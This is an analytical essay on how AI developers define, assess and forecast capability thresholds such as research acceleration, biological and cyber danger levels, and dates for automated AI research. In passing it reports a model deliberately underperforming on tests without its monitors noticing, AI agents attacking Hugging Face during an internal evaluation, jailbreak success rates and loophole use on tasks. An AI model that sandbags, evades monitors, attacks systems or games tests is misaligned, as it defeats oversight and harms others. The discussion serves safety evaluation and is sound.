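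Anthropic had placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below the threshold in the previous day's system card and judged that the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Mowshowitz objected strongly to the threshold judgement, which came only days after METR's report. He noted that METR's figure of 1.9 reflects Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. That difference explains some of the gap between the two documents, but he doesn't accept it as an excuse.

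An example with invented numbers shows how the same company can get different answers depending on which models it counts. Its baseline is again one index point a month. Its newest public model scores 20 points above the best model of 12 months earlier, a rate of 1.7 times the baseline. An unreleased model finished two months later adds six points, making 26 points in 14 months, or 1.9 times the baseline. The staff expect the next model to add eight more points three months after that, making 34 points in 17 months, or exactly twice the baseline.

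All three calculations are correct. An assessor who considers only the public model will conclude that AI has not doubled the speed of research, and one who includes the forecast will conclude that it has, even though they agree on how good each model is.

It's unclear what the question means for a single model, because one model doesn't have a rate of progress. An assessor might ask whether the pace of progress had doubled in the lead-up to that model, or whether it will double once the company's researchers start using it. Mythos 5.2 could fail the first test and pass the second. If a system card reports only whether "the model" has met the threshold, readers can't tell which test the developer used.

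### Deciding on a forecast

Anthropic had a good reason to allow forecasts. A faster trend shows up in benchmark scores only after a company has trained the models, so a rule based only on observed scores would take effect after the research it was supposed to govern. Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration supports this.

A forecast is much harder for anyone else to check. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model during its assessment but couldn't share them because of Anthropic's redactions. A rival who expected a multiple of 1.8 from the same models would reach the opposite verdict, and for now the public couldn't tell which forecast was better.

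A company that expects AI to double its pace of research within three months is in a different position from one that expects this within five years. Stating the period would distinguish the two cases and let outsiders check the forecast when the period ended.

McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and of where it stood against its policy. The Mythos 5.2 system card also said that more on acceleration would follow soon. On 12 November, two days after the determination, Zinner wrote that he had found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. According to the filing, Anthropic was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications".

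Under the policy, the company plans at this point to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it records critical AI-development activity and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models have harmful aims. These measures cover the whole organisation, so it makes some sense for the threshold that triggers them to describe the organisation too.

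### A level that belongs to a company

Unlike most capability levels, Anthropic's pace threshold depends on which developer is using the model. A rival that bought access to the same AI might speed up its progress by only 20% because it had fewer researchers, less computing power or a different history, even though the AI would be just as able to help with research.

A company far behind the leaders could also reach the threshold with unimpressive models. If it used a purchased AI to copy known methods, it might make two years of its usual progress in one and still be behind. The threshold also requires that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration, which might exclude this company because progress would get harder once it had nothing left to copy. But an assessor would have to predict that.

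A company can also drop below the threshold by slowing down. In September, during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety measures could catch up. If Anthropic halved its own pace, an assessor who relied on observed progress would find that it no longer met the threshold, even though its AI could still speed up research as much as before.

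## Deciding whether a model has reached a level of danger

Unlike Anthropic's research-speed threshold, a danger level describes a model rather than a company. Danger levels are hard to assess because nobody can run a decisive test, such as giving a model to novices and counting how many make a deadly virus. Assessors have to infer the answer from safer tests and then decide how much doubt to accept.

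### The words that need judgement

The table paraphrases three companies' definitions, with the words that need the most judgement in italics. The first four rows come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The wording for Anthropic follows *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of companies' terms. The last two rows follow Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

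| Level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give a *novice* (anyone with a *basic* relevant technical background) *meaningful* help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an *expert* to develop a *highly dangerous* new threat, or use laboratory equipment to make a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved |
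| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove *bottlenecks* to larger cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on *reasonably hardened* targets or by automating the discovery and use of *operationally relevant* flaws |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in *many hardened* real-world *critical* systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out *novel* attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
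| Anthropic CB-1 | *Significantly* help people with *basic* technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with *serious potential* for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic CB-2 | *Functionally* replace *world-leading* specialists throughout the development of a *novel* weapon |
| Google DeepMind, weapons of mass destruction | Give people with *low to medium* resources enough help to add expected harm on a *severe* scale |
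| Google DeepMind, cyber | Give *sufficient* help with *high-impact* attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

A hardened system is one whose makers have strengthened it against attack.

OpenAI's High level in biology and Anthropic's CB-1 describe nearly the same user, but their definitions use the words "meaningful" and "significantly" without giving a number for either. OpenAI also uses a 2021 baseline, so a new model can be High in biology even if it adds nothing to what a free model from 2024 already offered.

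Google DeepMind's levels depend on expected harm, which depends on how many people try to cause it as well as on the model. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%. The expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.1 if ten people try, and by 10 if 1,000 people try. Two assessors could therefore agree about the model but disagree about its level because one expects more attackers.

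The definitions also change. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026 to better match the danger it had in mind. According to ConductAtlas, the older version covered help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. But a model that made such a team much faster without being able to replace its best specialist might have met the old definition, and it would not meet the new one.

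In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise its framework, but in September it still judged GPT-6 Astra by the 2025 wording. OpenAI had anticipated in the framework that it would update the document before any model reached Critical, so the revision seems to have come too late for GPT-6 Astra, the first model that needed it.

### From a test score to a verdict

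OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest a model may have reached a level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so the tests have to keep up. Experts can then do a "deep dive", which may include work in a real laboratory. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which has the final decision.

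Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. A biologist first has to judge whether the questions resemble the problems that would stop someone from making a biological weapon. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making one, from the initial idea to the release, and a model could score well on average while being useless at one essential stage.

The assessor then has to judge how much the answers would help a novice. If a project involves 20 such problems and one wrong answer ruins it, a novice using a model that is right 90% of the time would succeed only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). With the same test score, the chance could be close to 100% if the novice can spot a failure and ask again. Novices may also ask the wrong question, or handle the samples badly after getting a perfect answer.

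The next step needs a threat model, an account of who would cause the harm, how, and how bad it would be. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Specialists in disease and terrorism would have to judge whether a novice's homemade pathogen could do that, and they couldn't judge it from a better score on the laboratory questions.

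Even after these steps, OpenAI's framework relies on "holistic judgment" rather than a formula. That is reasonable when a test may be faulty, but it makes the verdict hard to reproduce. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for including almost nothing about the tests, which readers have to look for in system cards. A company could therefore make a level easier or harder to reach by changing the tests, without changing the definition.

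Some models are judged by an earlier finding about the model they were distilled from. If OpenAI has found that a model is below High, models distilled from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their capabilities have increased significantly. This works if the distilled model can do no more than the original. But a distilled model that is trained further with reinforcement learning could overtake the original, so the exception matters more for reasoning models than it might seem to.

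### A trial with real novices

Hong and colleagues came much closer to testing the definition directly in a randomized trial published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a wet laboratory, where people handle real liquids and cells. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

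If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages correspond to four successes in one group and five in the other. By a standard calculation, such small counts are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by nearly 80% or almost tripling it. A trial would need roughly 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. So the result is decent evidence against a huge effect, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that many people would call meaningful.

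A later estimate put success on each task at about 1.4 times as likely with AI, but its uncertainty interval included no effect. Whether a factor of 1.4 is large depends on the threat model. If a weapon took five independent steps and AI had this effect on every one, the whole attempt would be 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, times as likely to succeed. But if nearly everybody fails at some step that AI doesn't help with, the chance of success stays tiny with or without AI.

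The trial was also out of date when it was published, because AI companies keep releasing models while researchers recruit people, supervise their laboratory work and analyse the results. At the recent pace, the highest ECI score rises in seven months by about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index doesn't measure how much models help with laboratory work, but a difference that large probably affects it.

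A delay like this matters more for a negative result than for a positive one. If the mid-2025 models had clearly helped novices, one could reasonably assume that their successors would too. They didn't clearly help, so we still don't know whether newer models would. A trial with four times as many people would be more precise, but it would probably take longer, and the models it tested would be even further behind the newest ones when it ended.

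### Acting before the evidence is in

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has reached a dangerous capability level. If the company declares a level reached only when somebody has shown that a model meets it, it treats this model as below that level. If the company acts whenever nobody can rule the level out, it must add safeguards.

The choice between these rules depends on the cost of each mistake. Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous model and N the cost of needless safeguards. If the safeguards work, adding them is worthwhile when the chance p that the model is dangerous satisfies:

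p × M > (1 − p) × N

If M is 20 times N, the company should act on any chance above 1/21, or about 5%. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, M may well be more than 20 times N.

OpenAI has used the cautious rule for several models, three of which are in the table. For one of these, Astra, the company later found the evidence convincing.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's position | What it rested on |
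|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user | Treated it as High in biology and chemistry | Precaution, without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model | Treated it as High in cyber | Precaution, because OpenAI couldn't rule the level out |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Could not rule out Critical in cyber | A few days of internal tests, along with expert assessments |
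| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Judged that it met Critical in cyber | Further tests, including working attacks on hardened software |

The models in the novice trial were from about the same time as ChatGPT agent. The trial's result makes it a little more likely that the first designation was a false alarm, but the trial was too small to settle the question. OpenAI had never claimed to know that the designation wasn't a false alarm.

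OpenAI seems to have changed more in response to the possibility that Astra was dangerous than in response to the confirmation. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after it concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent for risky actions. It estimated that its new monitoring systems added roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work they covered. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of a separate incident in July in which its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

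By September, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and judged them good enough for Astra's release. Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had done much of that work before the designation, so the designation required fewer new steps than the word "Critical" suggests.

### The evidence for calling Astra Critical

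OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence, each closer to the definition than the one before. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. But the definition concerns unknown flaws, and OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training.

It therefore built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During the test, Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack. These were real zero-days, but both were in one program, not yet in "many" systems.

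The last kind of evidence came from experts who tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found new flaws in both. It built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web page file, and another that gave an ordinary user complete control of the operating system.

In OpenAI's definition, "many hardened real-world critical systems" could mean many different programs or many computers in use. The published examples cover only a few programs, but they might be enough under the second reading, because a flaw in a popular browser could affect millions of computers, including some in hospitals and power companies. OpenAI may also have had more evidence than it described, and it would have good reason not to publish a list of working attacks.

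The phrase "without human intervention" is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI also described the threshold in plainer words, as a model that works "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a hint every few hours would meet the plain version but arguably fail the formal one. An assessor would therefore want to know how much the experts helped the model during their tests.

The designation still seems reasonable. Astra's attacks are much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, and if the first condition is in doubt, a model can still qualify under the second, which covers novel attacks from a high-level goal. But another competent assessor could have concluded from the same examples only that Astra probably qualified. The definition would have to specify a number of systems and a limit on human help before anyone could use it to determine which assessor was right.

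### One model in two products

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, as are the 5.2 versions that followed. Rediff reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted users for sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5.1 is the version for everyone else.

When Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, the finding also applied to Fable 5.1, because both products use the same parameters and so have the same underlying knowledge of biology. An assessor who tested only Fable and reported that the model was below CB-1 would have mistaken the effect of Fable's safeguards for a limit on the model's capability.

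Both measurements are useful, but for different decisions. Someone who stole the model's parameters would not get any filters that Anthropic runs around the model, so security against theft should depend on what the bare model can do. The decision to sell a product to the public should depend on what customers can get the model to do with those filters running. OpenAI's framework separates the two by requiring one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards.

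Internal use is another case to consider, because the company's own staff and experiments may use a model without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that its production safeguards would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack happened during an internal evaluation.

Astra's cyber scores need the same care, because OpenAI obtained the results on its newer set of V8 flaws with the access it gives approved defenders, not with the ordinary product. The ordinary product has several layers of protection. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, the model itself refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least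 once. Real attempts aren't independent, and other safeguards may catch them, but a product's danger still depends on how many attempts its developer allows.

### What a cautious label tells people

The case for acting on a possible danger gets stronger as models improve, because it becomes harder to show that a model can't do something. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without them noticing. That result gives no sign that Astra did this of its own accord. Still, a low score from a model with that ability is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from a model without it.

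Anthropic ran into a similar difficulty with automated research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the relevant threshold, but said that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy required only for models above the threshold.

Restricting a model can also do harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that the limits on Astra will also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own software. If Astra had been wrongly designated as dangerous, those organisations would lose useful help and nobody would be safer.

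People also learn less about a model from a cautious label. Suppose a company applies "High" to ten models, each with a 20% chance of having the capability. On average two of them have it, and the label doesn't show which. If the company waited for proof, the label would show that a model has the capability, but the proof might come only after somebody had used the model to cause harm.

OpenAI also made its scale less descriptive in 2025 by dropping the Low and Medium levels, because they had no practical role in its decisions. The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that those levels helped people compare models, even if they triggered no action. With only two levels left, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same cybersecurity rating, although Sol came out months later and OpenAI had treated the older model as High only as a precaution.

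The objection is right about what the label has lost, but that isn't a good reason to wait for proof before adding safeguards. A company can say "we are treating this model as High" and separately say how likely it thinks the model is to have the capability. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra, making clearly different claims in August ("cannot rule out") and September ("meets"). But it gave no probability in August, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it meant 5% or 60%.

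OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026. That may not be when a model could first automate an attack on a reasonably hardened target, though a timeline that lists only the label makes the two easy to confuse. A forecaster who had predicted that ability for 2026 couldn't claim success from the designation alone.

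## Forecasts that give a date for a capability level

Forecasters can claim success only if they said in advance what would count as reaching the capability level. They usually choose a measure, decide which value of it corresponds to the level, and extrapolate the recent trend to that value. The forecast date can then change because AI has progressed faster than expected or because the forecaster has picked a different value.

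The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, did both in 2026. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over programming and then develops into superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) during 2027. The first row of the table is based on the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the other two are based on Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), which the group published on 10 November.

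| Level | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Medians of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland), from April |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors |
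| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

The April forecasts are outdated, since the group now expects the more demanding SAR to arrive before those dates. The November forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose, so a long deliberate pause wouldn't prove them wrong.

The first two definitions compare a company that has lost its people with one that has lost its AI. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 10 units of software a month alone, its AIs could produce 11 alone, and together they produce 100. The company would rather lose the engineers, so by these definitions it has an automated coder, even though laying them off would cut its output by 89%. The same company would fall far short of full automation under a test like Planned Obsolescence's, which requires that firing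 the staff slow progress by less than 25%.

### How the target moves the date

In April the group still relied mainly on METR's time horizon to forecast the automated coder. Kokotajlo, its executive director, had thought that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, and he lowered this to one year. If horizons double every four months, as he estimated, the change brings the date forward by:

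4 × log₂(3) = 6.3 months

This calculation requires no new fact about AI, though Kokotajlo made the change because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He kept the same definition of an automated coder and revised only his view of which horizon corresponds to it.

Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which made a bigger difference than lowering the target from a three-year task to a one-year task. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours. A one-year task, or 2,000 working hours, is nine doublings above that, and a three-year task is about 10.6. Under his old assumptions, the wait would be 58 months. The faster doubling time reduces it to 42 months, and the lower target reduces it further to 36. On this rough calculation, the lower target accounts for a little over a quarter of the change.

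The required success rate can matter more. As with the eight-hour model, requiring a success rate of 80% instead of 50% makes the forecast date about 14 months later if later models have the same slope as Claude Opus 4.5.

The forecast date also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. At four months per doubling, using the first kind of task would make the date 17 months earlier, and using the second would make it four to six months later. Naam estimates much shorter horizons for real research work, which would make the date later still.

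All these figures assume a constant doubling time. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's model for depending heavily on whether each doubling is faster than the last. Changing the parameter that controls this could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters instead of 33.

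The choice of target horizon affects the forecast date less if doublings speed up. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, a one-year horizon arrives after about 24 months, compared with 36 if the doubling time stays constant. Raising the target to three years then adds only about two months, instead of six. An infinite horizon would arrive after 40 months.

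### Other measures of the same level

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) aren't sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they therefore switched their main measure to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. They subtract 1 from the uplift and extrapolate the resulting gain.

Kokotajlo estimated the uplift in August at 2x, expected the gain (the uplift minus 1) to double every five months, and guessed that an automated coder would provide 20x. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is about May 2028. In the group's full model, the required uplift is 32x, which would move the date only three and a half months later.

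The present uplift is much less certain. If it were 1.5x, the gain would be half as large and the date five months later. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest possible value, and starting there would add almost two years. A forecast based on uplift has a clearer target than one based on time horizon, but its starting point is less certain.

The third measure was the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him about the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because he guessed the parameters for each, and the post acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

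A forecaster can also compare events with a scenario instead of using the measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The scenario's rapid takeoff runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from month 32 to month 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026 their estimate had risen to 75%, which would move the takeoff to between August 2027 and the end of 2028. This method works only if later events follow the scenario's relative timing.

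### When AI changes the growth rate

These extrapolations become harder when AI helps develop its successors, because the growth rate then depends on how capable AI already is. The forecaster needs to know the current level to calculate when AI will reach the next one.

Suppose a company's models gain two index points a month and need 30 more to reach a certain level. At a constant pace, this takes 15 months. If AI help doubles the pace with every 15 points gained, it takes about eight months. AI help also shortens the time between levels. A level 15 points higher would take another seven and a half months at a constant pace, but about six weeks with AI help.

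Other factors slow AI progress. Easy improvements run out, and a better training method has no effect until a company trains a model with it. In August, the AI Futures Project added this training delay to its forecasting model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

Cotra used diminishing returns to estimate how much AI is now helping Anthropic's researchers. If AI has doubled overall progress while training compute grows as before, software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Under the square-root formula, that requires a labor acceleration of 4x to 9x. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the doubled pace takes even more labor. Her very uncertain guess is a labor acceleration of about 10x.

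That is close to the 12x in the informal polls of Anthropic's staff. The polled figure looked too high under the square-root formula alone because the formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cotra's calculation makes the polls a little more believable. She concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Changed dates in November 2026

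On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

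Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. In August Kokotajlo had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at 50%, and he too now expects it in 2027. Their post gives the results of several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only simulated futures in which AI has raised the pace to 1.7x by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of AI's research taste (its judgement about which ideas to pursue) | July or September 2027 |
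| Extrapolation of how much research uplift each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's records of research automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These methods all forecast the same capability level, so differences in definition can't explain why their dates differ by more than a year. The first date is also later if the model must match an estimate that AI had raised the pace to only 1.2x in May.

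Other forecasters changed their views less. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 a little under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. He argues that many people should have revised their dates months before they did, because the companies had already described their internal pace.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. An AI that excelled at AI research might still lack the data to master other fields, and METR's report provides no evidence about how long that would take. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't settled on a view. His objection weakens the 35% to 65% forecast for TED-AI but doesn't affect the forecast for SAR. He had previously largely confirmed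 METR's findings, but now also thinks that more compute for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration.

Some of the most widely quoted predictions give a date for a disaster rather than for a capability level. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. AI could become capable of causing such a disaster long before one happened, or without one ever happening. Mother Jones describes the six-month date as an outlier and reports that most people who worry about extreme risks think they are more likely a few years away.

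### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Larger groups mostly forecast later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, has two well-known questions about general AI, and the table gives its forecasts as of late July 2026. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers.

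| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, does well on a language puzzle and on school mathematics, and learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, does well on academic and programming questions, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
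| AI Impacts | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

In the Turing tests, the system has to pass for a person in conversation. The Metaculus rules are specific, but they can still miss what people care about. For "weakly general AI", the system's training data must include fewer than ten copies of the SAT, the American exam that supplies the mathematics questions. A model trained on much of the web probably had more than that in its training data, so it could be excellent at mathematics and still fail the rule. The later question requires skill at robotics, so a system that was superb at research but lacked that skill wouldn't qualify.

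The two Metaculus dates are just over four years apart. The same site collected them at the same time from crowds of similar size, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the definitions, especially the model car requirement.

Differences in definition explain much less of the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project. TED-AI is about as demanding as the panel's target, and perhaps more so, because it has to beat top experts. Yet the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028, more than 20 years before the panel's median.

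The conditions don't explain this gap either. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% at roughly the date when the chance, if they do agree by then, reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which is later than 2050. Some of the gap is due to timing, because the panel answered six months before METR's assessment, and Lifland moved his own date for SAR by about three years when he read that assessment. Most of the rest must be disagreement about progress.

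Differences in definition therefore probably account for several years of the range from 2028 to 2050, and different expectations about progress for most of the rest. This estimate is rough because slight changes of wording can greatly change survey answers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do the same for every occupation. Those targets are nearly equivalent, so it's hard to attribute the 69-year gap to either the definition or a considered view about progress.

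When a definition requires AI to outperform professionals in every occupation, it is especially hard to separate the definition's effect on a forecast from the panellist's beliefs about progress. Suppose a panellist expects AI to outperform professionals in all but one occupation by 2032 and in the last one by 2050. The last occupation delays the date only because the definition includes it, but the length of the delay, 18 years, depends on the panellist's beliefs about progress. A second panellist who also answered 2050 might expect slow progress in every occupation.

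Recent experience is some reason to favour earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But 18 months of results can't show how long it will be before AI can do the work of the last few occupations.

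### Whether a vague target matters

One could reply that a forecast with a vague target is still useful if any reasonable reading of the target gives nearly the same date. The calculations above partly support this. At a four-month doubling time, changing the required horizon from three years to one moves the date by six months, and changing the success rate moves it by 14 months. Switching from Redwood Research's easily checked tasks to typical tasks inside AI companies moves it by about two years. These shifts are all small compared with the two decades between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the expert panel's.

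They are large for someone who has to act on a forecast for 2027. A company that expects SAR in July 2027 might need to have its security ready by then, and a 14-month difference would determine whether that work is urgent or routine.

The reply also depends on progress being fast. If horizons doubled only once a year, the change from three years to one would move the date by 19 months, and the change in success rate would move it by almost three and a half years. People who expect slow progress therefore have the most reason to define their targets carefully, although doing so seems less urgent when the forecast date is far away.

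Fast progress on the measure isn't enough to reach a capability level soon if something else delays it. A forecaster can predict "superintelligence in 2027" without specifying SAR or TED-AI and lose little precision if the step from one to the other takes a few months. But if AI first needs a decade of data from other fields to reach TED-AI, the same prediction could be right about SAR and ten years too early about TED-AI.

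## Writing a level that can be checked, and rules that do not depend on one

Anyone who defines a capability level can fix in advance the kinds of settings that changed these forecasts. The table does this, using only invented values, for a level that might be called "eight-hour software work".

| Setting | Rule |
|---|---|
| Model and harness | The exact version the developer plans to use or sell, without its safeguards, in release 3.1 of a public harness |
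| Task set | 400 unpublished software tasks, each about eight hours long |
| Baseline | The length of a task is the time skilled people need when they have no AI and don't know the project |
| Success | In one attempt, the code passes hidden automatic tests and two of three software maintainers accept it. The model must manage this on at least 50% of the tasks |
| Cost limit | $400 of inference per task at list prices, or what eight hours of human work costs at $50 an hour |
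| Cheating | The tester closes the loophole and runs the task again, and only the second run counts |
| Margin of error | The best estimate decides, and the tester publishes a 95% interval |
| Who decides | A testing body that the regulator appoints |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027 |

A hypothetical model passes the hidden tests on 229 of 400 tasks. It uses a loophole on 15 of those, and fails all 15 once the tester closes the loophole. The maintainers reject 24 of the other 214 solutions. That leaves 190 tasks, or 47.5%, so the model hasn't reached the level.

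The next table changes one setting at a time. The results for the larger budget and the developer's harness are also invented. The result for the changed baseline assumes that people who know the project are three times as fast, and that the model's odds of success fall with task length the way Claude Opus 4.5's did.

| Change | Result | Level reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that used a loophole count as successes | 51.3% | Yes |
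| The hidden tests decide without the maintainers | 53.5% | Yes |
| The model may spend $4,000 per task | 52% | Yes |
| The model runs in its developer's own harness | 54% | Yes |
| The top of the 95% interval decides | 52.4% | Yes |
| People who know the project set the task lengths | 32% | No |
| The model must succeed on 80% of the tasks | 47.5% | No |

Five of the seven changes reverse the verdict on the same model because its score is close to the threshold. A model that solved 90% of the tasks would reach the level in every row.

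The maintainers' votes are the weakest part of the specification. If the maintainers had rejected 14 solutions instead of 24, the model would have scored exactly 50%. Two assessors given the same votes will agree, but another panel of maintainers might vote differently, so it matters who appoints the panel.

The test has an expiry date because its tasks may leak into training data and because a fixed cost limit buys more as prices fall. It would be sensible to let only the test expire and keep any duties in force until the regulator has replaced it, since a developer would otherwise gain from every delay.

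As with an index score, the regulator would still have to explain why this level deserves a legal duty.

### What a given actor could get from the model

The specification gives the model one harness and one attempt, but an attacker can choose the harness and the number of attempts. Goemans and colleagues describe a standard that accounts for this. It is based on what an actor with given resources and time could get from the model, and a threat model determines who that actor is.

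This takes an evaluator much more work than running a benchmark. In the case of the five competent programmers with three months and $100,000 of inference compute, the evaluator has to recruit people like them and let them build their own harness, fine-tune the model if an attacker could, and try again when something fails. One team isn't enough, because if a fifth of such teams would succeed, three teams would all fail 51% of the time and ten would all fail 11% of the time. Ten teams would use 150 person-months of skilled work and $1 million of compute.

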